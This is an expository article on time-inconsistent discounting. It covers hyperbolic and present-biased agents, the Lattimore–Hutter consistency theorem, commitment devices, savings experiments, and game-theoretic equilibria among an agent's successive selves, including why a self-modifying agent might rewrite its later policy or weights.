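# Self-modification incentives created by time-inconsistent discounting

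## What it means for an agent to disagree with its later self

A discounting rule determines how an agent weighs near rewards against distant ones. Most such rules give a reward less weight the further off it is. Under some of them, called time-inconsistent, the relative weight of two future dates changes as the dates approach. An agent with a time-inconsistent rule can choose the plan it considers best today, then abandon it next month because another now looks better, even though it has learned nothing new.

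People cope with this problem with deadlines, locked savings accounts and promises to friends. An agent that can edit its own program can act more directly by rewriting the later self that would abandon the plan. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that any agent with versatile enough actuators can in principle alter its own source code, and they ask whether it will want to. The answer depends partly on how the agent discounts the future.

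### Histories, policies and value

In the standard model, at each time step the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur, so it is a complete plan for the agent's life.

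The expected discounted value of a policy is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect at each later step if it follows the policy, with each reward multiplied by the weight for that step. An optimal policy maximizes this value. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two reasons for using weights. They can keep the sum finite for an agent that may run forever, and they allow rewards to count differently depending on when they arrive. Doubling all the weights doubles the value of every policy but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between weights affect what the agent does.

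The idealized agent of this theory is AIXI, a universal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, updates these weights as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of environments. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable goal-driven agent. The definition requires a horizon or a discounting scheme, and Genewein and colleagues point out that for tasks of no fixed length there is no uniquely right one. However well it predicts, AIXI will therefore go back on its plans if its discounting scheme is time-inconsistent.

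### A reversal in numbers

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But when offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, many of the same people take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter use this example, which comes from psychological experiments on delayed payment, and note that an agent can behave this way while maximizing its discounted reward at every moment.

Suppose the agent must choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and it multiplies each payment by a weight of 1/(1 + days of delay). This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then slowly. Today the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. The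 table compares this with geometric discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies the weight by a constant factor, here 0.95.

| Days until the $100 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 | Geometric: $100 | Geometric: $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 21.46 | 22.43 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 63.02 | 65.86 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | 100.00 | 104.50 |

The hyperbolic agent changes its mind nine days before the first payment, when it values the two options equally. The geometric agent values the $110 at 1.045 times the $100 on every day of the month, so it waits for the $110.

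### Weights that travel with the agent and weights that stay with the date

In the economist Paul Samuelson's classic 1937 model, an agent uses one discount curve for its whole life. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) lets the curve change with age. The agent at time k has its own list of discount weights, dᵏₜ, one for each later time t. (The superscript marks which self is weighing; it is not a power.) A full description of how an agent discounts is then a table of weights, with a column for every self.

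The two most important ways to fill in the table are sliding discounting and date-based discounting. Under sliding discounting, the weight depends only on the delay t − k, so each self applies the same curve starting from its own present. Under date-based discounting, each date has a fixed weight, whichever self is evaluating it. The distinction predates this notation. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) illustrates it with champagne on 26 September. A drinker may care about that date because it is a certain number of weeks away, in which case its weight will probably rise as it approaches, or because it is the drinker's birthday, in which case its weight stays the same.

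The reversal happens because the agent restarts its hyperbolic curve every morning. The same curve causes no reversal if it is fixed to the calendar. Suppose today is day 1 and each day t permanently has the weight 1/t. Today these are exactly the hyperbolic agent's weights, so the $100 on day 31 is worth 3.23 and the $110 on day 32 is worth 3.44. These values are the same when day 31 arrives, and the agent waits as planned. The date-based agent does become more patient with age. On day 1 it gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and on day 31 it gives tomorrow 31/32 of the weight of today. But its earlier selves gave days 31 and 32 the same relative weights, so they agree with its later self about whether to wait.

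### When all the selves agree

Lattimore and Hutter define discounting as time-consistent if, in every possible environment, all the agent's selves have the same set of optimal policies. A hyperbolic agent's discounting is therefore inconsistent even if the agent never faces a choice on which its selves disagree, because they would disagree in some other environment.

Their characterization theorem gives the exact condition. Discounting is time-consistent if and only if, for each time k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

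dᵏₜ = αₖ · d¹ₜ for all t ≥ k.

The first self and a later self rank policies the same way in every environment if and only if the later self's weights are a rescaled copy of the first self's remaining weights. Rescaling is enough because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. It is also necessary. If the later self's weights are not a rescaled copy, then the ratio dₜ/dₛ differs between the two selves for some date s and later date t. Let r be a number between the two ratios, and consider an environment where the only choice is between a reward of r at date s and a reward of 1 at date t. The self with the lower ratio takes r, and the self with the higher ratio waits.

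The choice between $100 and $110 is an example of this construction. Thirty days before the first payment day, the agent gives the second payment day 31/32, or about 0.97, of the weight it gives the first. On the first payment day, that fraction is 0.5. The two selves disagree because the ratio of the sums, 100/110 or about 0.91, lies between these values. With the later payment fixed at $110, they would disagree in the same way over any earlier payment between $55 and roughly $106.56.

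The theorem implies that geometric discounting is the only consistent form of sliding discounting. Under sliding discounting, every self uses the same curve, so the second self gives date t + 1 the weight that the first self gave date t. If the discounting is also consistent, the second self's weight for date t + 1 is α₂ times the first self's weight for that same date. Therefore d¹ₜ = α₂ · d¹ₜ₊₁, and the weight falls by the same factor, 1/α₂, at every step. Strotz had already reached this result for continuous time and called it the harmony case. He explained that under a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a consumer who divides spending between those two years in 1956 has no reason to divide it differently a year later.

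Later authors often shorten this to the statement that only geometric (also called exponential) discounting is consistent. Skalse and Abate (2025) do so in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. The statement is correct in their setting, because they consider only weights that depend on delay. Without that restriction, any list of date-based weights is consistent, including one that gives every step up to some last date a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0.

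Under the theorem, even a rounding error in an agent's geometric weights can make the agent time-inconsistent, but a second theorem of Lattimore and Hutter shows that selves who nearly agree lose little from their disagreement. As the first self measures it, the loss from later changes of plan is at most the sum of the step-to-step changes in the weights, plus a remainder for the distant future that can be made arbitrarily small.

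### Impatience without inconsistency

An agent can give the future little weight without changing the relative weights it gives to different times. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. An agent that discounts by a constant factor of 0.75 per step is impatient. It values the options at about 42.2 and 34.8 at step 0, and at about 56.3 and 46.4 at step 1. It prefers the smaller, earlier reward both times, so its earlier and later selves agree.

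If the factor is instead 0.95 at step 0 and 0.75 from step 1 onward, the first self values the options at about 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait for the 110, but the second self overrules it. This agent starts out much the more patient of the two, and it is the one with a reason to restrain its successor. An agent can also have a reason to restrain a more patient successor. If it begins at 0.75 and will later move to 0.95, it prefers the 100 at first but can foresee that its later self will hold out for the 110. By its current preferences, waiting is a mistake, so it would gain by preventing it.

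Gan and colleagues also point out that inconsistency has more than one source. Their agent discounts at a constant rate within each plan, but the rate changes with age. A hyperbolic agent keeps the same discount curve throughout its life, but it applies different rates to different delays and measures those delays from the present each time it plans. Both agents violate the rescaling condition. An agent that barely values tomorrow still satisfies it if its discount rate stays constant.

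### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

A time-inconsistent agent's behavior depends on what it foresees. Skalse and Abate give an example in which rewards are weighted hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + steps of delay). An agent can go home or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. If it buys, it can then go home or exercise, which has a reward of −16 followed by a reward of 30 one step later. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, going straight home is worth 0, and buying without exercising is worth −1. Once the agent is at the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

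A naive agent plans as if its later selves will follow its present plan. It buys the membership, goes home instead of exercising, and ends up with −1, the worst of the three results. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will choose and plans around them. It sees that it would never exercise, so it keeps its money and gets 0. Game theorists call such a plan, in which no self can gain by deviating alone, a subgame-perfect equilibrium. To get 1, an agent has to keep acting on its original preferences after they have changed. Skalse and Abate call a policy that does this resolute, but they don't address what makes the agent stick to it.

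Commitment is any act that removes or penalizes later options so that a later self carries out the present plan. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who knows that evenings are dangerous and pours the drink away in the morning. Strotz had already analysed a consumer who binds future spending. In the gym example, guaranteeing the exercise would raise the sophisticated agent's utility from 0 to 1, so at the start it would give up as much as 1 for that guarantee.

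The naive agent would pay nothing, because it expects to exercise anyway. A geometric discounter would also pay nothing, and it would be right, because it buys the membership only if the exercise and its benefit, valued from inside the gym and then discounted by one step, are together worth more than the fee of 1. They must then be worth more than 0 from inside the gym, so any geometric agent that buys also exercises. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that under exponential discounting, the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all simply the optimal ones. Demand for commitment therefore requires both inconsistent weights and the foresight to notice them.

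### Rewriting the policy or rewriting the goal

Pouring away the drink changes the world, but an agent with access to its own program can change itself instead. Everitt and colleagues model two ways of doing so. In policy modification, each action combines something done in the world with the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself. In utility modification, the second part of the action is a new utility function, which scores how well things are going, and the next self acts to do well by that score. Rewriting the discount weights is closer to utility modification, since it also changes how later selves evaluate the future.

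The gym-goer could use either method. It could install a policy of exercising on arrival, whatever the self in the gym would have preferred. Or it could leave the choice open but give the later self the weights 1/2 and 1/3 that the first self used for those two steps. Exercising is then worth −8 + 10 = 2 to the later self, which does it willingly. In principle, changing the goal can produce any behaviour that changing the policy can. Everitt and colleagues observe that for any policy, one can write a utility function that gives maximum utility exactly when the latest action agrees with that policy.

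Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this sense. A policy maps whole histories to actions, so an agent that acts differently after new experience may still be following the same policy. The hyperbolic agent that takes the $100 has not modified itself either. It runs the same program on day 31 as on day 1, but applies it from a new starting point. Editing that program would be a way to stop the reversal.

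Everitt and colleagues assume modification-independence, which means that a rewrite affects the world and the agent's utility only through the actions the rewritten agent goes on to take. Self-editing is then neither good nor bad in itself, and the agent can have a reason to refrain without a built-in penalty. They also give their agents a constant geometric discount, which rules out disagreement over timing. They prove that in this setting an agent makes only harmless rewrites if it predicts their effects and judges them by its present utility function. The sophisticated gym-goer can predict equally well and also judges by its present utility, but it discounts hyperbolically, and a rewrite that gets the exercise done is worth up to 1 to it.

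## A saver who binds later choices

Economists first posed the problem for a person deciding how much to save. Strotz imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock of wealth to spend over a known span of years and faces no uncertainty. The consumer chooses the best spending plan and starts following it, but will generally want to change it later unless the discount rate is constant. Strotz saw nothing irrational in the change itself, but thought a rational person would allow for it in advance.

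Naive consumers never bind their later choices. They resolve to start saving next month, then make the same resolution when next month comes. Strotz called them spendthrifts. Sophisticated consumers can bind their later selves, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaviour. Strotz called this precommitment. If they can't bind their later selves, they can still choose the best plan that those selves will follow, which he called consistent planning.

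Strotz found many examples of precommitment in ordinary life. People joined Christmas Clubs, which paid poor interest and restricted withdrawals. Strotz took his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest he gave up. He thought that joining the army was perhaps the supreme device open to most people, and that recruits should expect to regret it, since a commitment has no purpose if no later self wants to escape it. Precommitment can also support spending rather than saving, since someone who borrows to pay for a present pleasure binds later selves to repay the loan.

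Strotz compared the successive selves to a family of brothers. The eldest divides the year's income from an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and the next brother will take charge. He can set up an irrevocable trust or be especially generous now to the brothers his successor will neglect. Strotz concluded that it makes little sense to ask what "the consumer" wants over a lifetime, because the selves want different things and no neutral party ranks them.

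### What a lock is worth

Strotz allowed the discount curve to have almost any shape. Most later work uses a simpler one, called present-biased or beta-delta discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 in a paper on national saving and David Laibson applied to individual consumers in 1997. The agent gives present utility a weight of 1 and gives utility τ periods away a weight of βδ^τ, with β below 1. The weights therefore run

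1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

The factor δ is an ordinary geometric discount, and β is an extra reduction that applies equally to all future periods. The weight is multiplied by δ from one future period to the next, but by βδ from the present to the next period. When a future period becomes the present, β no longer applies to it, and the agent's plans change.

A saver has wealth of 1 to spend over three periods, with no interest, β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Spending c in a period gives utility ln c. To maximize a weighted sum of logarithms, the saver divides the money in proportion to the weights. The first self has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it spends 1/2 now and wants to spend 1/4 in each later period. The second self has weights of 1 and 1/2 for the remaining two periods, so it spends two thirds of the 1/2 it inherits and leaves one third. Actual spending is therefore (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the first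 self planned (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

By the first self's weights, the two outcomes are worth

- plan kept: ln(1/2) + ½ ln(1/4) + ½ ln(1/4) ≈ −2.079
- plan broken: ln(1/2) + ½ ln(1/3) + ½ ln(1/6) ≈ −2.138

The difference is about 0.059. To express it as money, suppose the first self could secure its plan by reducing its wealth from 1 to W. Each period's spending would fall in the same proportion, changing the first self's utility by (1 + ½ + ½) ln W, or 2 ln W. Setting this equal to −0.059 gives W ≈ 0.971, so the first self would give up to about 2.9% of its wealth to stop the second self from changing the plan.

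The price depends heavily on how biased the saver is. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Share of the remainder that the second self spends | Most the first self would pay for a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.09% of wealth |
| 0.7 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 7.2% |

A lock is almost worthless when the bias is mild, because a slightly uneven division of a fixed sum barely lowers the first self's utility. The lock also does not curb the first self's own indulgence, because that self spends half the wealth in the first period whether or not it can bind its successor.

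Foresight alone does not change how much the first self spends here. Suppose the first self knows exactly what the second will do but cannot prevent it. If the first self spends c, the second will divide the remaining 1 − c in the same two-to-one ratio, whatever the amount. The first self then maximizes ln c + ln(1 − c) plus a constant, which again gives c = 1/2. Pollak proved in 1968 that with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated consumers follow the same path. A time-consistent saver with permanent weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three dates would follow it too, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* uses the term "effectively consistent" for such cases. An observer could not tell the three savers apart from their spending alone. Only the sophisticated saver would pay for a lock on later choices, so offering one would distinguish it from the other two.

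Once the second self holds the remaining half of the wealth, it would pay up to 5.5% of that half to escape the plan. If the first self had relied on a smaller fine, the second self would pay it and overspend anyway, and the first self would have done better with no fine.

### Whether a best plan exists

A saver who cannot bind later choices must rely on consistent planning, which is harder to define than Strotz supposed. He worked in continuous time, where each self is in charge only for an instant, and concluded that the consistent planner should discount at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which the true discount curve falls at the present moment. Under the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + days of delay), that rate is 100% per day, and the planner would apply it to every future date.

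Tyson (2007) recounts in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that Pollak soon found Strotz's analysis defective. In Strotz's derivation, each self rearranges a fixed amount of spending within its own brief interval, while spending at all other times does not change. But a real saver also chooses how much to leave to later selves, who respond to the amount they receive. Pollak's correction started a long debate about how to describe equilibrium in a game between a person and their future selves.

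In 1973 Peleg and Yaari treated each period's decision-maker as a separate player and showed that a best consistent plan may not exist. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a four-period version of Peleg and Yaari's example, with β = 1/2, δ = 1, and utility equal to consumption.

The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. The second self can then play safe by consuming 0.4, which guarantees 1 in each of the last two periods. Or it can be greedy by consuming 1, which leaves the third self to choose between γ immediately and 1 a period later.

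The third self values the later 1 at 1/2, so it grabs γ if γ is more than 1/2 and waits otherwise. If the second self expects the third self to wait, greed is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and safety is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the second self is greedy. If it expects the third self to grab γ, greed is worth 1 + γ/2, which is never more than 1.4, so the second self plays safe.

The first self wants γ above 1/2, because the third self's weakness then acts as a threat that makes the second self play safe. But γ comes out of the first self's consumption, so it wants γ only barely above 1/2. Choosing 0.51 is worth 1.69 to it, choosing 0.501 is worth 1.699, and the value approaches 1.7 as γ falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the third self is indifferent and can choose to wait, in which case the threat disappears and the value drops to 1.5. The first self therefore has no best choice, since any γ above 1/2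 can be improved by moving closer to 1/2, and no γ at or below 1/2 does as well as 0.501.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this difficulty is general. With continuous consumption and more than three periods, a broad family of present-biased preferences fails to yield a best consistent plan in some decision problem. Peleg and Yaari's remedy lets each self's predicted behaviour depend on the choices earlier selves faced as well as on what they consumed. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this often makes behaviour jump in response to tiny changes. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist. In *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (1986), Bernheim and Ray consider plans in which past decisions matter only through the present state of affairs. Such plans do not exist in general, but they do when production is uncertain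 and the horizon is finite.

There can also be too many equilibria. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, recall that Krusell and Smith put a present-biased saver into a standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria. In that case, even a saver who knows their future preferences perfectly can't deduce from them what their future selves will do.

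These problems are milder for an agent with finitely many options and a known last period. The last self picks its best option, the self before it picks its own best option given that choice, and so on back to the present. Lattimore and Hutter adapted the economists' game to agents that act step by step in general environments. Still, a self that can bind its successors avoids the game, and Strotz thought that people would always prefer to bind them if there were no uncertainty.

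### Whether people buy commitment

Laibson argued in 1997 that people already commit themselves on a large scale by putting much of their wealth into houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell. Tyson is sceptical. People have other reasons to buy a house, as Laibson granted, and a retirement plan with tax advantages may be a government's way of influencing savers rather than a device savers sought to control themselves. A cleaner test would offer people a restriction that has no benefit besides commitment.

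Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), ran such a test with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid 4% a year, the same as the bank's ordinary account, so clients earned no extra interest for accepting the restriction.

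Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Of these, 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. For a small fee, 167 also took a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. Only two set up automatic transfers into the account. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the control group. That was a gain of 81 percentage points relative to savings before the experiment.

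The survey also asked clients to choose between hypothetical payments at different dates. About 27% were more impatient about near payments than about distant ones, the pattern in the choice between $100 and $110. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. The link between these answers and opening the account is the most informative result in the study, because the other possible explanations for inconsistent answers, noise or a feeling that distant payments are less certain, would not give anyone a reason to lock up money. The savings gain is harder to interpret, because clients also wrote down a specific goal for the account, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that a labelled pot of money may itself encourage saving.

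People's demand for locks doesn't prove that they consist of selves with different goals. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a single person whose preferences never change but who finds it hard to resist temptation. Such a person would also pay to keep the temptation out of reach, and would be glad to have done so in every period. Ashraf and colleagues accept that their results fit either explanation.

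Penalties in existing contracts are even weaker evidence of present bias. Some economists think present bias among borrowers explains why some credit contracts offer good terms for early repayment and punish delay. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) shows that competing lenders would offer contracts with similar penalties to time-consistent borrowers whose patience varies randomly from one period to the next. These borrowers would accept the penalties as part of a loan, but they would have no reason to give up access to their own savings without getting something in return.

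*When Commitment Fails* (John 2015) reports a later trial with 913 low-income people in the Philippines, some of whom were randomly offered an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for defaulting on it. The offer again raised average savings substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have set the penalties too low. If so, like the saver whose fine was below 5.5%, they recognized their bias but underestimated it.

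Most people in the first trial turned down a free lock that a marketer had brought to their door, and commitment contracts are uncommon outside such trials. Strotz had already offered the explanation that people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep options open. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, quantifies this idea in a model of procrastination. Demand for commitment in the model depends on how much the value of a person's time varies from day to day, how costly delay is, how far the person underestimates the bias, and what the commitment itself costs. With realistic values, the costs often far exceed the benefits that the person perceives, and the paper concludes that demand for commitment is the special case rather than the rule.

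The trials support the idea that an agent able to edit itself would have an incentive to bind its later choices, since some decision-makers whose preferences reverse will give up options and ask for nothing in return. The low demand for locks is a poorer guide to what such an agent would do, because people misjudge their own bias and locks cost them time and money. A program that can read its own discount weights should be less likely to misjudge them, and an edit may take almost no time or money. Uncertainty would make such an agent hesitate too, but it could deal with much of that uncertainty by installing a policy that covers every possible history, whereas the bank's clients got a lock with three exceptions.

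In another respect, the bank's clients were better placed than a self-modifying agent, because somebody else held the key. If the agent's later self can also edit the program, it can undo the earlier self's edit, and it will want to unless that edit also changed its discount weights. No savings trial tests this, because the clients could not alter their own preferences.

### Steering a biased agent from outside

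An outsider can also restrict a biased agent that never asked for help. Laibson (2018) argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that private institutions do this for people. Even people unaware of their bias may join an organization because its members have done well, and its restrictions come with membership.

Kleinberg and Oren's 2014 graph model can be used to calculate what such an outsider should change. The model represents a project as a network of stages joined by arrows, with a start, a goal and no loops. Each arrow is a task with a cost. At every stage, a naive agent adds up the costs along each route to the goal, counting the next task in full and multiplying the cost of all later tasks by β. It performs the first task on the route with the lowest total and then recalculates. Reaching the goal brings a reward r, which the agent counts as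 βr until it gets there. If every route's total exceeds βr, the agent gives up.

Deleting an arrow removes an option, and much of the research on the model concerns which arrows to delete so that the agent reaches the goal. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) study an outsider who also wants the agent to complete certain critical tasks on the way. The outsider can both delete existing arrows and add new ones from a given list, and aims to make as few changes as possible.

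In their example Bob, an engineer with β = 1/2, has to deliver a piece of software. His manager, Alice, offers a reward of 36, which Bob counts as 18. She needs him to perform a full evaluation, which lies only on the thorough route. A second thorough route has the same cost but skips that evaluation, and Bob ignores it. His other options look like this from the start:

| Route | Task costs | Total cost | Cost as Bob sees it |
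|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, with full evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 22 | 16 |

Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice deletes its second task, he switches to the simplified route, which he finds just worth doing, and still skips the evaluation. So she also adds a link of cost 1 from the first stage of the simplified route to the stage just before the evaluation. At the start, Bob perceives the cost of a route through this link as 10 + (1 + 10 + 10)/2 = 20.5, so he doesn't plan to use it and sets out on the simplified route. After one task, he perceives the cost of finishing that route as 8 + 8/2 = 12, and the cost of finishing through the link as 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11. He takes the link, performs the evaluation and finishes at a total cost of 31, which is more than the cost of the thorough route he had considered not worth doing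 at the start.

Alice succeeds only because Bob is naive. A sophisticated Bob would foresee the crossing and see that every route he would actually follow appears to total at least 20, more than the reward of 18, so he would never begin. By contrast, a bank's locked accounts appeal to customers who can foresee their own behaviour.

Belova and colleagues intend the model to apply to autonomous agents as well as to people. They prove that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly does not exist. The problem stays NP-hard even on graphs of treewidth 2, where treewidth measures how far a graph departs from a simple branching tree. Their main algorithm runs in time |L|^O(tw) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the graph, where tw is the treewidth and |L| is the number of different total costs that routes to the goal can have. The outsider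 can therefore compute the best intervention efficiently when the project's graph is close to a tree and its routes have few distinct total costs.

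## An agent with a fixed look-ahead that keeps postponing its reward

In the savings example, the change of plan cost the first self the equivalent of 2.9% of its wealth. Another kind of inconsistent discounting can make an agent lose all of its reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives a weight of 1 to the present step and the next, and a weight of 0 to every later step. The two-step window moves forward with the agent, so this is a form of sliding discounting.

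At each step t, the agent can either collect a reward of t/(t + 1) or wait. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and 3/4 at step 3. The agent can collect only once and receives no reward for waiting.

At step 1, collecting is worth 1/2 and waiting one step to collect is worth 2/3, so the agent waits. At step 2 it could collect the 2/3, but the 3/4 available at step 3 is now within its window, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. A longer window doesn't help, because an agent that counts ten steps always plans to collect nine steps from now. An agent that counts only the present step does better than either, because it takes the 1/2 immediately.

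A geometric discounter eventually stops waiting, and all its selves agree on when to collect. With a discount factor of γ per step, it gains by waiting at step t only if γ(t + 1)/(t + 2) is more than t/(t + 1), which simplifies to (t + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the agent waits three times and collects 4/5 at step 4. With γ = 0.999, it collects 31/32 at step 31.

The agent postpones forever because it weights all rewards in its window equally and the window moves forward with each step. If the window ended at a fixed date, say step 10, the agent would wait until then and collect 10/11. If the agent kept its two-step window but multiplied the next step's reward by 0.95, it would collect at step 4, just as the full geometric discounter does. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for zero-sum games commonly search to a fixed depth, which gives them a moving window. This seems to cause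 serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing with delay.

### The selves as players in a game

The postponing agent is naive because it assumes its future selves will follow its current plan. To work out what an agent should do if it knows they may not, Lattimore and Hutter treat its selves at different times as players in a game, as Peleg and Yaari did with the saver.

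The first example lasts three steps. The first self has the weights [2, 1, 2] and the second has [∗, 3, 1], where the asterisk marks the past step. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, the second self can take either 3 immediately, or 1 immediately and 3 at the last step.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value to first self | Value to second self |
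|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice to make |
| Continue, then take the 3 immediately | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait for the 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent expects 9, so it continues. The second self then takes the immediate 3, which leaves the first self with 5. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, which is worth 8. If the first self could make the second self wait, it would get 9.

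Commitment is therefore worth 1 to the sophisticated agent and 4 to the naive agent, though the naive agent sees no need for it. Foresight alone would gain the naive agent 3 of those 4. The second self, by its own weights, loses 3 if it has to wait, so it would undo the commitment if it could.

### Subgame-perfect policies

A policy is subgame-perfect if, after every possible history, the self acting at that point cannot increase its own expected discounted reward by changing its action while all the other selves follow the policy. This includes histories that never occur under the policy, such as the one in which the sophisticated agent passes up the reward of 4.

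Working backwards from the last step finds such a policy, but this method can't be used when there is no last step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame-perfect policy still exists for any discount weights if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and if the value any self can expect from beyond a given step approaches zero as that step gets later. The first condition excludes cases like Peleg and Yaari's saver, who could always do slightly better by moving closer to 1/2.

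In the proof, Lattimore and Hutter consider, for each n, a version of the environment that gives no reward after step n. Backward induction yields a subgame-perfect policy πₙ for that version. The agent has only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same one. Among those, infinitely many also prescribe the same action after every one-step history. Repeating this for longer histories defines a limit policy that matches infinitely many of the πₙ up to any given step.

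No self can gain by deviating from the limit policy. If one could, then for some large n it could also gain by deviating from πₙ in the shortened environment, because the distant future counts for almost nothing. But πₙ is subgame-perfect there, which rules out such a gain.

The condition on the distant future matters in the postponing environment. Suppose every self gives every step a weight of 1. The selves then agree completely, but there is no best policy, because collecting later is always better and never collecting is worst. There is no subgame-perfect policy either. A self would collect only if no later self were going to, but then the next self would want to collect. So an agent can have trouble with endless postponement even if its discounting is consistent.

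The condition in the 2011 version of the paper does not exclude this case. It applies to one policy at a time, and any single policy either collects the reward at some step or never does, so no policy has any reward left to expect in the distant future. The journal version, published in 2014, excludes the case by requiring that the most any policy could still obtain shrink to zero over time.

Lattimore and Hutter left the general continuous-time problem open. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) shows that a sophisticated agent deciding when to stop in continuous time may have no equilibrium rule. Researchers still use several definitions of equilibrium for such problems, as *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) describes.

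Even in discrete time, the existence proof gives no method for finding the policy. Gan and colleagues give one for an agent whose discount factor changes with age and approaches a limit. After some step T, all selves can share one optimal policy, so the agent can work backwards from T. This may fail only if the limit is one of a finite number of values at which substantially different policies tie for best.

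Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a subgame-perfect policy can begin with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. The problem is EXPTIME-hard even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and 0 afterwards. If the first self could bind its successors, it would only need the best policy for its own constant factor, which it can find in polynomial time. Commitment can therefore save an agent a lot of computation as well as protect its plan.

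### Rival equilibria

A sophisticated agent with the two-step window does collect a reward, but it has two subgame-perfect policies. One is to collect at the first odd step and wait at any even step, and the other swaps odd and even. Each policy is stable because every self that collects expects the next self to wait. Under the second policy, self 1 waits because self 2 will collect 2/3, and self 2 collects because self 3 would wait and anything later lies outside self 2's window.

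The odd policy yields 1/2 at step 1 and the even policy yields 2/3 at step 2. The first self can get at most 2/3 by its own weights. The value of commitment therefore depends on which policy the agent expects its later selves to follow. The first self would give up as much as 1/6 to bind them if it expected the odd policy, and nothing if it expected the even one. Binding would be worth the full 2/3 to the naive agent.

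Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can settle the matter by waiting, since it moves first and prefers the even policy. But the second self can reason the same way. If it waits too, and its successors follow the odd policy, it gets 3/4 instead of 2/3. If every self reasons like this, the agent again postpones its reward forever.

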